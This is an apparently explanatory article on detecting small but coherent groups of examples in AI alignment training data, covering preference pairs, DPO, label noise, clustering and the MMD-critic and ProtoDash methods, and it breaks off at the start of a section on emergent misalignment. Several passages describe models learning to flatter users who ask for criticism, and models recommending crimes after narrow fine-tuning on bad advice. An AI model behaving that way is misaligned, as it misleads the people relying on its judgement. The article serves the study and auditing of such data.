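# Finding sizable minority groups of examples in AI alignment training data

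## Minority modes, outliers and the data that trains a model's behaviour

A minority mode in a training dataset is a coherent group of examples that makes up a small share of the data but recurs often enough to teach a model a consistent lesson. In statistics, a mode is a peak in a distribution, and a minority mode is a lower peak alongside a taller one. Minority modes matter in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, because developers shape a language model's behaviour with datasets too large for anyone to read. A few thousand examples that reward flattery, or compliance with dangerous requests, can be present in such a dataset without noticeably changing its summary statistics. A group of that size may also be the only record of a preference that some users really have.

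### Instruction data, preference pairs and safety data

Developers first train a language model to predict a large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Its instruction data pairs each prompt with an example response to imitate. Its preference data consists of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The marks may come from human annotators, another language model acting as judge, or a fixed rule. Safety data can take either form. It contains harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful, with responses that show when to refuse and when to help.

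The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers trained the version meant for everyday chat on 2,152,112 instruction prompts and 259,922 preference prompts. Three safety collections supply about 5% of the instruction prompts and about 10% of the preference prompts. The rest cover chat, mathematics, code, science and several smaller subjects.

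Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the instruction data by raising the probability it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example responses. Any pattern that recurs in the responses becomes more probable along with their content.

Preference pairs call for a different method, since they record only that one response beat another. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and marks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, it gives the probability of the observed mark as

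$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point 73%, a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the marks in the dataset as probable as possible. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

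Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It uses as its score the amount by which training has raised a response's probability, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before training. Putting that score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for one pair:

$$L(y_c, y_r) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

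Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Lowering the loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't specify which difference between the two responses led to the preference.

### Share, coherence and direction

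Three properties together make a group of examples a minority mode. Its prevalence is small: the group is a minor share of the dataset. It is coherent, meaning that its members resemble one another in some respect more than they resemble the rest. And it has a direction, in that the same kind of response wins again and again. (In instruction data, where nothing is rejected, direction means that the example responses share a trait.)

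Direction can be made exact. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, take a yes-or-no feature $f$ of a response, such as "uses bullet points", and compute how well it predicts the mark on its own:

$$\text{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_c) > f(y_r)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(f(y_c) = f(y_r)\big)$$

A value of 0.5 means the feature carries no information about which response won. If the two responses are drawn independently, and the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and $p_r$ of rejected ones, the formula reduces to $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}|p_c - p_r|$, where the absolute value selects whichever direction predicts better.

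Suppose a dataset has 260,000 preference pairs, about the size of the Olmo 3 set. In 2% of them, or 5,200 pairs, users present their own theory or plan and want an opinion. Only the chosen response praises the idea in 90% of these pairs, and only the rejected response does in the other 10%, so praise predicts the preference label with 90% accuracy. In the other 254,800 pairs, praise is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, and the labels mostly favour correct and clear answers. The 5,200 pairs are a minority mode, and a model could learn from them to flatter people who ask for criticism.

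An outlier, by contrast, is an isolated example with few or no close neighbours, such as one garbled transcript or a single prompt in a language that appears nowhere else. Random label errors don't form a cluster, because they can fall anywhere in the dataset. Like a minority mode, the majority has coherence and direction, but it is large enough to set the dataset's averages.

Under this definition, a mode can be good or bad. The safety prompts that make up 10% of the Olmo 3 preference data may well form one, and the developers included them on purpose.

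It also leaves open how small "small" is, and there is no agreed threshold. Research on outliers doesn't settle the question, because the share of examples labelled as outliers ranges from 0.17% to more than half across the 52 standard test datasets collected in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2023). At the lower end, a group matters if it can change the trained model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found that their clusters of prompts often held about 0.1% of the data, which would be 260 pairs in the 260,000-pair example, and suggested that a cluster so rare may have no noticeable effect. When they wrote a trait into 5% of the examples at both the SFT and the DPO stage, the models picked it up. The effective minimum presumably depends on how consistent the group is and on how much other data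 supports or contradicts it.

### Why random errors cancel and a mode does not

Each training example contributes a gradient, a vector that describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that example better. Training follows the sum of these vectors. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, worked out how the length of the sum depends on how closely the gradients align. If $m$ gradients of equal length point the same way, the sum is $m$ times as long as one of them. If they are mutually perpendicular, it is only $\sqrt{m}$ times as long. With 5,200 examples, the sum is 5,200 times as long in the first case and about 72 times as long in the second. Real groups fall between these extremes because even similar examples differ in most of their details, but the part their gradients share still grows in proportion to the number of examples.

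Unlike the mode, 5,200 pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset, with their marks swapped by mistake, would have no theme. They would share only their opposition to what the model learns from the correct marks. At the start of DPO, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so swapping the marks on a pair exactly reverses its gradient. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the expected total gradient is therefore $(1 - 2\varepsilon)$ times the error-free one. At 2%, the total is 96% of the error-free gradient plus a small random remainder, so the model still learns the same things, slightly more weakly.

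*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) turns this arithmetic into a remedy for noise at a known rate. In the form given by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_c, y_r) - \varepsilon\,L(y_r, y_c)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

The correction assumes that every pair has the same error rate, so it can do little about a mode, where the unwanted marks are confined to one region.

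Experiments support the claim that scattered errors do limited harm. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on each. The models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50% instead of reversing, so the models still ranked most pairs correctly, but with less confidence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the relation it studied between scale and performance still held when 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless values, though the fit was slightly looser and more samples may be needed to average out the noise.

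However, the effect of label errors depends on where they fall. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped 30% of labels in two ways. Swapping labels on the pairs with the clearest preferences left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping them on the most ambiguous pairs nearly destroyed it. Actual annotation errors look more like the second case than like random swaps. Disagreement in preference data typically rises on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). Errors that are concentrated on one kind of prompt and biased in the same direction are already a minority mode.

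The adding-up argument is also strongest early in training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that once a model handles the regular examples correctly, a small set of difficult ones strongly influences the gradient. Chatterjee saw a similar pattern in images of handwritten digits when 25% or 50% of the labels were randomized. The model learned mainly from the clean examples at first and from the corrupted ones later. A model trained for long enough can memorize isolated errors. The Olmo 3 developers went through their preference data only once, which gives the model less opportunity to do so.

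### Why outlier filters and average scores miss the group

A common way to clean data is to delete examples that have no close neighbours. One standard score is the distance from an example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k$ usually between 5 and 30. A garbled transcript gets a high score. But for each of the 5,200 flattery pairs there are 5,199 others like it, so its thirtieth neighbour is probably close and its score looks ordinary. Methods that compare the density around an example with the density around its neighbours have the same problem, because the neighbours are in the group too.

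Statisticians call this effect masking. *Hierarchical Reference Sets for Robust Unsupervised Detection of Scattered and Clustered Outliers* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes it in networks of sensors and other devices, where hijacked machines that all behave abnormally in the same way make one another appear normal. In an example from *Isolation Distributional Kernel* (2020), a widely used detector rated a small, remote cluster as less anomalous than many points on the fringes of the normal clusters. Some detectors look for "micro-clusters", but the analyst has to specify how large one may be. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) set the limit at fewer than ten points.

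Summary statistics fail for a simpler reason, which is that they average the mode with the rest of the data. The gap in praise between chosen and rejected responses is 80 percentage points inside the mode and zero outside it, so it is only 1.6 points across the whole dataset. Praise therefore predicts the mark with an accuracy of 0.508, which few people would investigate. Curci and colleagues note a worse case, in which opposite biases in two subject areas cancel out across the dataset, but a model still learns each bias in the area where it occurs.

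Accuracy on held-out data can even be higher for the worse model, because the held-out pairs carry the same marks as the training pairs. Suppose a reward model agrees with the marks on 75% of ordinary pairs, and the mode that favours flattery makes up 2% of all pairs. If the model has learned to reward flattery and agrees with 90% of the marks in the mode, its overall accuracy is 75.3%. If it has not learned this and agrees with only 10% of them, its overall accuracy is 73.7%.

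Medical imaging researchers encountered a version of this problem earlier. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) showed that good average results can hide performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that nobody had labelled. The affected subsets tended to be rare and to have poor labels, subtle distinguishing features or misleading correlations.

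### Four places where a mode can sit

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the product of three steps: someone writes a prompt, one or more models generate two responses, and someone marks one of them as chosen. In symbols, with $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the responses and $y$ for the mark,

$$P(x) \cdot P(r_A, r_B \mid x) \cdot P(y \mid r_A, r_B, x).$$

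A minority mode can arise at any of these steps, or from the people and models that carry them out.

Prompts are the easiest to picture. The 5,200 requests for an opinion form a group by subject alone, before anyone has read a response.

A group of examples can also be distinguished by how the two responses in each pair differ. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contested topics, Movva and colleagues found that 4% of pairs differed in whether a response gave substantive information on abortion, and that giving it raised a response's chance of being preferred by 11 percentage points. If both responses had always declined, a model could not have learned this preference from the same prompts.

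Labels form a separate mode when one coherent part of the data reverses the preferences given to similar pairs elsewhere. For example, most annotators might choose a refusal over a harmful answer, while one batch of annotations consistently favours the harmful answer. Sorting the texts by topic will not separate that batch, because its texts look like all the others.

Minority patterns can also come from the people and models that produce the data. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of annotators in another dataset, Community Alignment, preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although annotators overall strongly preferred lists. For part of the *Olmo 3* preference data, a large model wrote every chosen response and a much smaller one wrote every rejected response, so any consistent difference between the two models' responses also predicts which response is labelled as chosen. Curci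 and colleagues proved that this kind of bias does not shrink as the dataset grows. When they trained a small model on response pairs from single fixed pairs of models, its average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points. Training on the original data, in which an AI judge ranked responses from many models, raised it by 4.8 points. The bias in their experiment affected the whole dataset, but the same formula holds for any part of it.

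An example can belong to the majority in one respect and to a minority in another. A flattery pair, for instance, has an unusual prompt, but its responses may come from the same two models as most of the data, and its chosen response may have the same headings and bullet points as most other chosen responses. An analyst who groups the data by formatting would then miss that the pair is unusual.

### Tools for finding groups

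Most searches begin with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of often a thousand or more numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For preference pairs, it helps to subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. The difference keeps what distinguishes the responses and drops much of what they share. It also records which response was preferred, so it can separate two groups of pairs with similar texts but opposite labels.

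Clustering divides the embedded examples into groups. The k-means method starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Hierarchical clustering starts with each example as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, producing a tree that the analyst can cut at any level. With either method, the analyst has to choose the number of clusters, and that choice strongly affects whether minority modes are visible. With 260,000 pairs and 10 clusters, the average cluster has 26,000 members, and one of them will probably absorb the flattery group. With 1,000 clusters the average is 260, and the group may split into twenty pieces that each look negligible. Fifty clusters would give an average of 5,200, the size of the flattery group, but the analyst would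 not know that size in advance, and k-means does not necessarily produce clusters of equal size. It is therefore sensible to try several values and look for groups that persist.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let an example belong to several groups at once. An SAE is a small network that represents an embedding, or a language model's internal state, as a few active features from a larger set, then tries to reconstruct the original from those features alone. Because only a few features can be active, each tends to match something a person can recognize, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses the request". Movva and colleagues used 32 features, with about four active for each pair. A larger set can split one behaviour into several narrow features, which Bhalla and colleagues dealt with by clustering the features.

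Data attribution starts with a behaviour of the trained model and estimates which training examples contributed to it. The most direct definition of a group's contribution compares two training runs, one with the group and one without it. If $B(D)$ is the rate of the behaviour after training on dataset $D$, the contribution of a group $G$ is $B(D) - B(D \setminus G)$. Measuring this separately for each of 260,000 pairs would take 260,000 further training runs, so researchers use approximations such as influence functions, which estimate an example's effect from gradients.

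### A cluster is a hypothesis

Finding a group of 5,200 similar pairs does not establish that the model learned anything from them. The pairs are grouped by the similarity of their embeddings, which may reflect their topic rather than what they teach. The group may be too rare or too inconsistent to affect the model, or other data that teaches the opposite may cancel its effect. The model may also have learned the behaviour earlier, during SFT, rather than from the preference pairs. Even a feature that predicts the annotators' marks well may only be correlated with what they cared about, though a model can still learn that feature, as Movva and colleagues point out.

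Bhalla and colleagues tested such predictions by training a model and comparing its responses before and after DPO. Predictions based on features of the responses accounted for about 90% of the variation in what changed ($R^2 = 0.9$), while those tied to particular clusters of prompts accounted for 58%.

That comparison checks a whole set of predictions at once. To test one group, a developer can retrain the model without the 5,200 pairs and measure how often it flatters people on new prompts. A second run, without 5,200 randomly selected pairs, shows how much of the change comes from having less data. Swapping the labels on the original pairs is a stronger intervention than removing them, because it turns 5,200 examples in favour of flattery into 5,200 against it. If the model flatters just as often after the pairs are removed or swapped, the cluster was probably not the cause, or at least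 not the only one.

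## MMD-critic: choosing examples that a summary leaves out

MMD-critic is an algorithm that summarizes a dataset with a few typical examples (prototypes) and then lists examples that the summary represents badly (criticisms). Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced it in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* to help people understand complex datasets. In the slides for their talk, they label the prototypes "majority" and the criticisms "minority", so a minority mode should appear among the criticisms. With the published formula, though, a mode may contribute only one example to a list otherwise made up of isolated points. A small calculation shows why this happens and how to change the formula for a search of alignment data.

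### Comparing a dataset with its summary

The algorithm needs a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that takes two examples and returns their similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, x') = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the distance between the two embeddings. An example has similarity 1 with itself and almost 0 with anything far away. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A small $\gamma$ gives a wide kernel, under which even fairly distant examples count as similar, and a large $\gamma$ gives a narrow one.

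Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses these similarities to measure how far apart two sets of examples are. For a dataset $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and prototypes $z_1, \dots, z_m$, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m} k(z_i, z_j).$$

From left to right, the terms are the average similarity within the dataset, twice the average similarity between the dataset and the prototypes, and the average similarity within the prototypes. If every example were a prototype, the three averages would be equal and the result would be zero.

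The name comes from an equivalent definition. Take a large class of smooth functions, average each one over the dataset and over the prototypes, and find the function whose two averages differ most. The difference is the MMD, and the function that produces it is the witness function. Apart from a constant factor, it is

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, z_j).$$

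The witness is the average similarity of $x$ to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. It is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data, negative where they over-represent it, and close to zero where the two densities match.

Kim and colleagues took the witness function from work on checking statistical models. In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (2015), Lloyd and Ghahramani drew samples from a fitted model, computed the witness function between the samples and the real data, and looked at the examples near its peaks and troughs. One of their models was an early kind of neural network that generates handwritten digits. Its most over-represented images included a 2 and a 3 that looked much alike. To check that the problem wasn't specific to one network, they trained 1,500 and took one sample from each. The peaks still showed wrong digits,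 such as a 0 where the network should have drawn a 7.

Lloyd and Ghahramani based their conclusion that the networks shared these mistakes on how the method had behaved on a simpler dataset, Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light. They fitted a bell curve to all but the two outliers and tested it against the whole dataset. The test gave a p-value of about 0.5, which is no sign of a misfit, although the curve explained the outliers very poorly. They wrote that, with a smooth kernel, the test detects "dense" discrepancies, and detects outliers only when these have distorted the fitted model. This makes it useful in a search for minority modes. MMD-critic uses the same witness function to compare a dataset with its prototypes, whereas Lloyd and Ghahramani compared a dataset with samples from a model.

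### Selecting prototypes and criticisms

The best prototypes are those with the smallest squared MMD from the dataset. Because the average similarity within the dataset is the same whatever the prototypes, the algorithm can drop that term and maximize what remains with its sign reversed. For a set $S$ of $m$ prototypes, the objective is

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j \in S} k(x_i, x_j).$$

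The positive part measures relevance, since it is large when the prototypes lie in dense regions of the data. The negative part measures redundancy and penalizes prototypes that resemble one another.

There are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose ten prototypes from 10,000 examples, so MMD-critic searches greedily. It starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds whichever example gives the highest score:

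$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \Big\{ \arg\max_{u \notin S_t} J(S_t \cup \{u\}) \Big\}.$$

Choosing ten prototypes then takes about 100,000 evaluations of $J$. The greedy result reaches at least 63% of the best possible score if adding an example never lowers the score and adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one.

With the prototypes fixed, the algorithm selects a set $C$ of criticisms by a similar greedy search, this time maximizing

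$$\sum_{l \in C} |w(x_l)| + \log \det K_{C,C}.$$

The sum is largest when the criticisms are examples where the data and the prototypes differ most in density, in either direction. $K_{C,C}$ is the matrix of similarities among the criticisms. Its determinant is 1 when the criticisms have nothing in common and approaches 0 when two of them are nearly identical, so its logarithm penalizes repetition. Without such a penalty, all the criticisms could come from one small region of the data.

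### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 points, with 9,400 in cluster A, 500 in cluster B and 100 isolated. Any two different points have a similarity of 0.5 if they are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. All the prototypes are in A, and there are enough of them that a typical point in A has an average similarity of 0.5 to them. The summary therefore leaves out B, which is a minority mode.

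| Group | Points | Average similarity to the data | Average similarity to the prototypes | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 9,400 | 0.47 | 0.5 | −0.03 |
| Cluster B | 500 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Isolated | 100 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |

A point in B is similar to the other 499 points in B, so its average similarity to the data is about 500 × 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.025. An isolated point is similar only to itself, so its average is 1 / 10,000. The witness is therefore 250 times higher in B than at an isolated point. A filter that favours points with distant neighbours would rank the isolated point above those in B.

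The published objective loses most of this advantage because it uses absolute values. A has 94% of the data but all of the prototypes, so the summary slightly over-represents it. The largest absolute value, 0.03, is in A, so the first criticism is another ordinary majority point. The second comes from B, with a gain of 0.025.

From then on, the diversity penalty determines which points are chosen. Two points from B have a similarity table with ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, whose determinant is $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. Adding a second point from B therefore changes the objective by $\log 0.75 = -0.29$, a drop over ten times as large as the gain from its witness value. A second point from A incurs the same penalty. An isolated point incurs no penalty and adds 0.0001, so the method picks isolated points until none are left. A list of ten criticisms would contain one point from A, one from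 B and eight isolated points, and a reader would have no reason to think that the point from B belonged to a group of 500.

The penalty is too strong because the two parts of the objective are on different scales. The witness value in a group that the prototypes miss can't exceed the group's share of the data, which is small for a minority group, but the logarithm has no lower limit. In this example, after choosing one point from B, the algorithm would choose an isolated point over a second point from B even if the similarity between the two B points were only 0.16.

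Using the signed witness removes A from the list, because only positive values then count. Multiplying the diversity term by a weight $\lambda$ deals with the isolated points:

$$\sum_{l \in C} w(x_l) + \lambda \log \det K_{C,C}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.03$, the penalty is 0.009 for the second point from B and at most 0.021 for any later one, so every point in B scores higher than any isolated point. The penalty still spreads the selection across groups when there are several modes. If 200 of the points in A formed a third cluster without a prototype, the search would take four points from B and then one from the smaller group. The right $\lambda$ depends on the witness values and on how closely the members of a group resemble one another, neither of which the analyst knows beforehand.

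Leaving out the diversity term may be simpler. The analyst can compute the signed witness for every example, keep those with the highest values, and cluster them. In this dataset, the points with positive values are the 500 in B and the 100 isolated ones. Clustering them produces one large group and many single points, and also shows the size of the group, which a list of ten criticisms cannot.

### Too many prototypes, or too narrow a kernel

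The example assumed that every prototype was in A. Under the assumptions above, the formula for $J$ implies that the greedy search takes its first nine prototypes from A and its tenth from B. A point from A has an average similarity to the data 0.445 higher than a point from B, but each new prototype from A is also redundant with those already chosen. After the tenth choice, B has 10% of the prototypes but only 5% of the data, so its witness value falls from 0.025 to −0.025, while the value in A rises to 0.02. B now appears among the prototypes instead of the criticisms. An analyst therefore has to read both lists, count how many examples lie closest to each prototype, and repeat the search with different numbers of prototypes.

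The width of the kernel matters more. If two points in B have similarity $s$, the witness in B is $1 + 499s$ times its value at an isolated point. That ratio is 250 when $s = 0.5$, 6 when $s = 0.01$ and 1.5 when $s = 0.001$. With a very narrow kernel, each point is similar only to itself, so every point that is not a prototype, including those in A, gets the same witness value of 0.0001, and the choice of criticisms is arbitrary. If the kernel is too wide, it no longer separates A from B, and the prototypes in A appear to represent both.

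The mathematical guarantee for the greedy search holds under a condition that calls for an extremely narrow kernel. As Szabó (2017) sets out in seminar slides that share the paper's title, it is enough that the similarity between any two different examples is at most

$$\frac{1}{n^3 + 2n^2 - 2n - 3}$$

of an example's similarity to itself. For 10,000 points, that is about one in a trillion. At that width, a cluster of 500 is indistinguishable from 500 outliers. The documentation of a software library, DEEL's *MMDCritic*, recommends the Gaussian kernel because it meets the condition, but the kernel does so only when $\gamma$ is large enough.

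The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the greedy search works without it. In the worked example, the first prototype lowers $J$ from 0 to −0.06, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply, yet the first nine prototypes still summarize the majority sensibly. For a search for minority modes, it seems better to give up the guarantee and choose a kernel wide enough to connect the members of a group. Lloyd and Ghahramani chose the width by cross-validation, estimating the density from four fifths of the data and keeping the width that best predicted the remaining fifth. That favours a width suited to the bulk of the data, so it is worth trying several widths and looking for groups that appear at more than one.

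### Digits, dogs and a pilot with four people

The experiments in the 2016 paper give only indirect evidence about minority modes. Kim and colleagues classified new images from a set of US Postal Service handwritten digits by their nearest prototype, without using criticisms, and made about as few errors as with rival methods, or fewer. In a separate figure, they showed some of the selected digits and commented that the criticisms "clearly capture outliers". Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces the results in journal-club slides of the same title.

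For photographs of two dog breeds, the paper used a different representation, an embedding of 2,048 numbers per photograph from an image-recognition network. The criticisms for one breed included a black-and-white picture and dogs in motion. Those for the other included dogs in costumes, which the paper calls "unusual, but potentially frequent". Costumed dogs could well be a minority mode, but confirming this would require counting the costumes in the dataset, and the paper reports no such count.

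The pilot study tested whether the selected examples help people. Participants saw six groups of animals, such as different kinds of fox, and had to say which group a new photograph belonged to. The groups appeared in four forms: all the images, prototypes only, prototypes with criticisms, or a random selection of the same size.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
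| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random examples | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

There were four participants, all men, though the authors' talk slides say there were three. Each answered 18 questions that counted, spread over the four conditions, so each accuracy figure is based on roughly 18 answers. The difference between 75% and 87.5% is about two answers. The standard deviations were 41 and 20 percentage points, far too large for the study to establish that criticisms add anything to prototypes. The advantage of prototypes over random examples is larger, but it is also based on very few people.

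NIPS (2016) published the reviews alongside the paper, and two of the reviewers identified further gaps. One suggested that the participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms, a condition that the pilot didn't include. The other wrote that the criticism step looked like outlier selection. The paper compared that step only with ways of choosing prototypes, not with any outlier method, and the reviewer considered those baselines "straw-men".

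The worked example suggests that the outlier objection applies to the published algorithm but not to the witness function. The signed witness alone is close to the opposite of an outlier score, since it gives a point in the mode 250 times the value of an isolated one. With the unweighted diversity term added, eight of the first ten criticisms are outliers. One of the questions at the end of Jitkrittum's slides is what happens without that term. In this example, the list of criticisms would fill with points from A under the published absolute values, or with points from B under signed values.

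Users of the method also tend to think of criticisms as outliers. *Python package for the MMD Critic method*, an implementation on PyPI, the main repository of Python software, describes criticisms as "outliers, roughly speaking". Kim and colleagues listed a comparison with outlier methods, using human participants, as future work. For alignment data, a more direct experiment would be to plant a group of known size in a dataset and count how many of its members each method returns.

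### ProtoDash: prototypes with weights

A successor removes some of these difficulties. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, give every prototype a weight of zero or more, so that the summary can record how much of the data each one stands for. Leaving out a constant, the method looks for the prototypes and weights $\mathbf{w}$ that maximize

$$\mathbf{w}^{T}\boldsymbol{\mu} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{w}^{T} K \mathbf{w},$$

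where $\mu_j$ is the average similarity of example $j$ to the dataset and $K$ is the table of similarities among the candidates. At each step, ProtoDash adds the example with the largest value of $\mu_j - (K\mathbf{w})_j$ and then recomputes all the weights. That quantity is the signed witness function, with weighted prototypes in place of equal ones. The next prototype is therefore the point that the current summary under-represents most.

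In the worked example, ProtoDash would select 18 points from A and then one from B. The point from B would have about half the weight of each prototype from A, and it would be the criticism because Gurumoorthy and colleagues treat the least-weighted examples as criticisms. The witness is so low at isolated points that none would enter the summary until it contained almost 5,000 prototypes. ProtoDash has no diversity term that could change this order. It gives lower priority to points similar to an existing prototype only because that prototype already partly accounts for them.

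ProtoDash also works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, including the Gaussian kernel at every width. Its guarantee is weaker and depends on the kernel matrix. It is faster than a full greedy search because it checks one number for each candidate instead of solving an optimization problem for each.

ProtoDash can also summarize one dataset with examples from another, which may be the most useful extension for auditing. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by gradually skewing the target dataset until it contained a single digit, while drawing the prototypes from an unchanged, balanced set. As the skew increased, ProtoDash selected more examples of that digit and gave them more weight. A developer could similarly summarize a new preference dataset with pairs from an older one that people have already checked. If the older dataset has nothing like a mode in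 the new one, no choice of prototypes can represent that mode, and its witness value stays positive however many prototypes the developer allows.

### What preference pairs would require

As of December 2026, no published audit of language-model alignment data appears to use MMD-critic. *Sample What You Say* (2026) uses one of its components, the signed witness function, for a different purpose. It trains language models to produce outcomes with specified probabilities, using the function to reward outcomes that a model produces too rarely and penalize those it produces too often. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits preference pairs from Anthropic by measuring how the likelihood of a human choice changes once a model has seen similar pairs. The audit found 3,873 flawed records, and filters that scored each record in isolation missed more than 99% of them. This result is encouraging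 because an MMD-based audit would also depend on comparing neighbours, but it does not test MMD-critic itself.

The dataset described earlier, with 5,200 flattery pairs among 260,000, shows what such an audit would involve. Its kernel has to compare preference pairs rather than single texts. One option is to represent each pair by an embedding $p$ of the prompt and a difference $d$, the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's, and to multiply two Gaussian kernels:

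$$k\big((p,d),(p',d')\big) = e^{-\gamma_1 \lVert p - p' \rVert^2} \, e^{-\gamma_2 \lVert d - d' \rVert^2}.$$

Two pairs then count as similar only if their prompts are alike and their chosen responses differ from their rejected ones in similar ways. Without the factor for prompts, the kernel would also treat pairs that reward the same trait as similar, even if their subjects are unrelated.

If the flattery pairs have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another and none to the rest, the witness is about 0.01 inside the group. For an isolated pair, it is 1 / 260,000, or about 0.000004. The total discrepancy is a much weaker signal than the witness. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) shows that when a group with share $\varepsilon$ contaminates a known background distribution, the witness is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and squared MMD to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the group halves its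 witness value but divides its contribution to squared MMD by four. A developer who tracks only the overall distance between two datasets could easily overlook a 2% group that the witness function would reveal.

The full kernel matrix for 260,000 pairs has 68 billion entries and takes up about 270 gigabytes at four bytes each. But the witness uses only average similarities, which can be estimated from a random sample. Comparing every pair with 2,000 randomly selected ones requires 520 million similarities. The sample would contain about 40 flattery pairs, enough to estimate a witness value of 0.01 with a typical error of 0.0016. For a group of 260 pairs, 0.1% of the data, it would contain only about two members, and the error would be nearly as large as the value. Groups that small require a sample of perhaps 50,000 pairs.

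Drawing a random sample of pairs for people to read takes even less work. But *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* points out that random selections are not guaranteed to include something close to every example, particularly when the data has many dimensions or several modes. Here, 100 random pairs would contain about two flattery pairs. A reader might notice them, but would have little reason to treat them as a group.

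The number of dimensions is a more serious obstacle than the number of pairs. The witness function is a difference between two density estimates, and Lloyd and Ghahramani warn that such estimates vary so much in high-dimensional spaces that they can become uninterpretable. They used principal component analysis to reduce their data to the two dimensions along which it varies most. On a synthetic dataset with ten dimensions, the witness function then clearly identified the one cluster that their model had fitted badly. Text embeddings have far more dimensions, and a 2% group adds little to the overall variation, so the same reduction could discard the direction that sets the group apart. Features chosen for their meaning, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, might preserve it better, provided that one of them activates on praise.

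## Bad-advice datasets: measuring which examples change a model's values

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in a language model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples that are bad in only one narrow way. A model that has learned to give poor career advice may also recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. A few thousand short examples on a single subject cause the change, so researchers can leave some of them out, retrain the model and measure the difference. Bad-advice datasets are therefore a good test for data attribution, which ranks examples by their estimated effect on a trained model. MMD-critic and clustering use only the similarities between examples, so they don't estimate that effect.

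### Narrow training, broad effects

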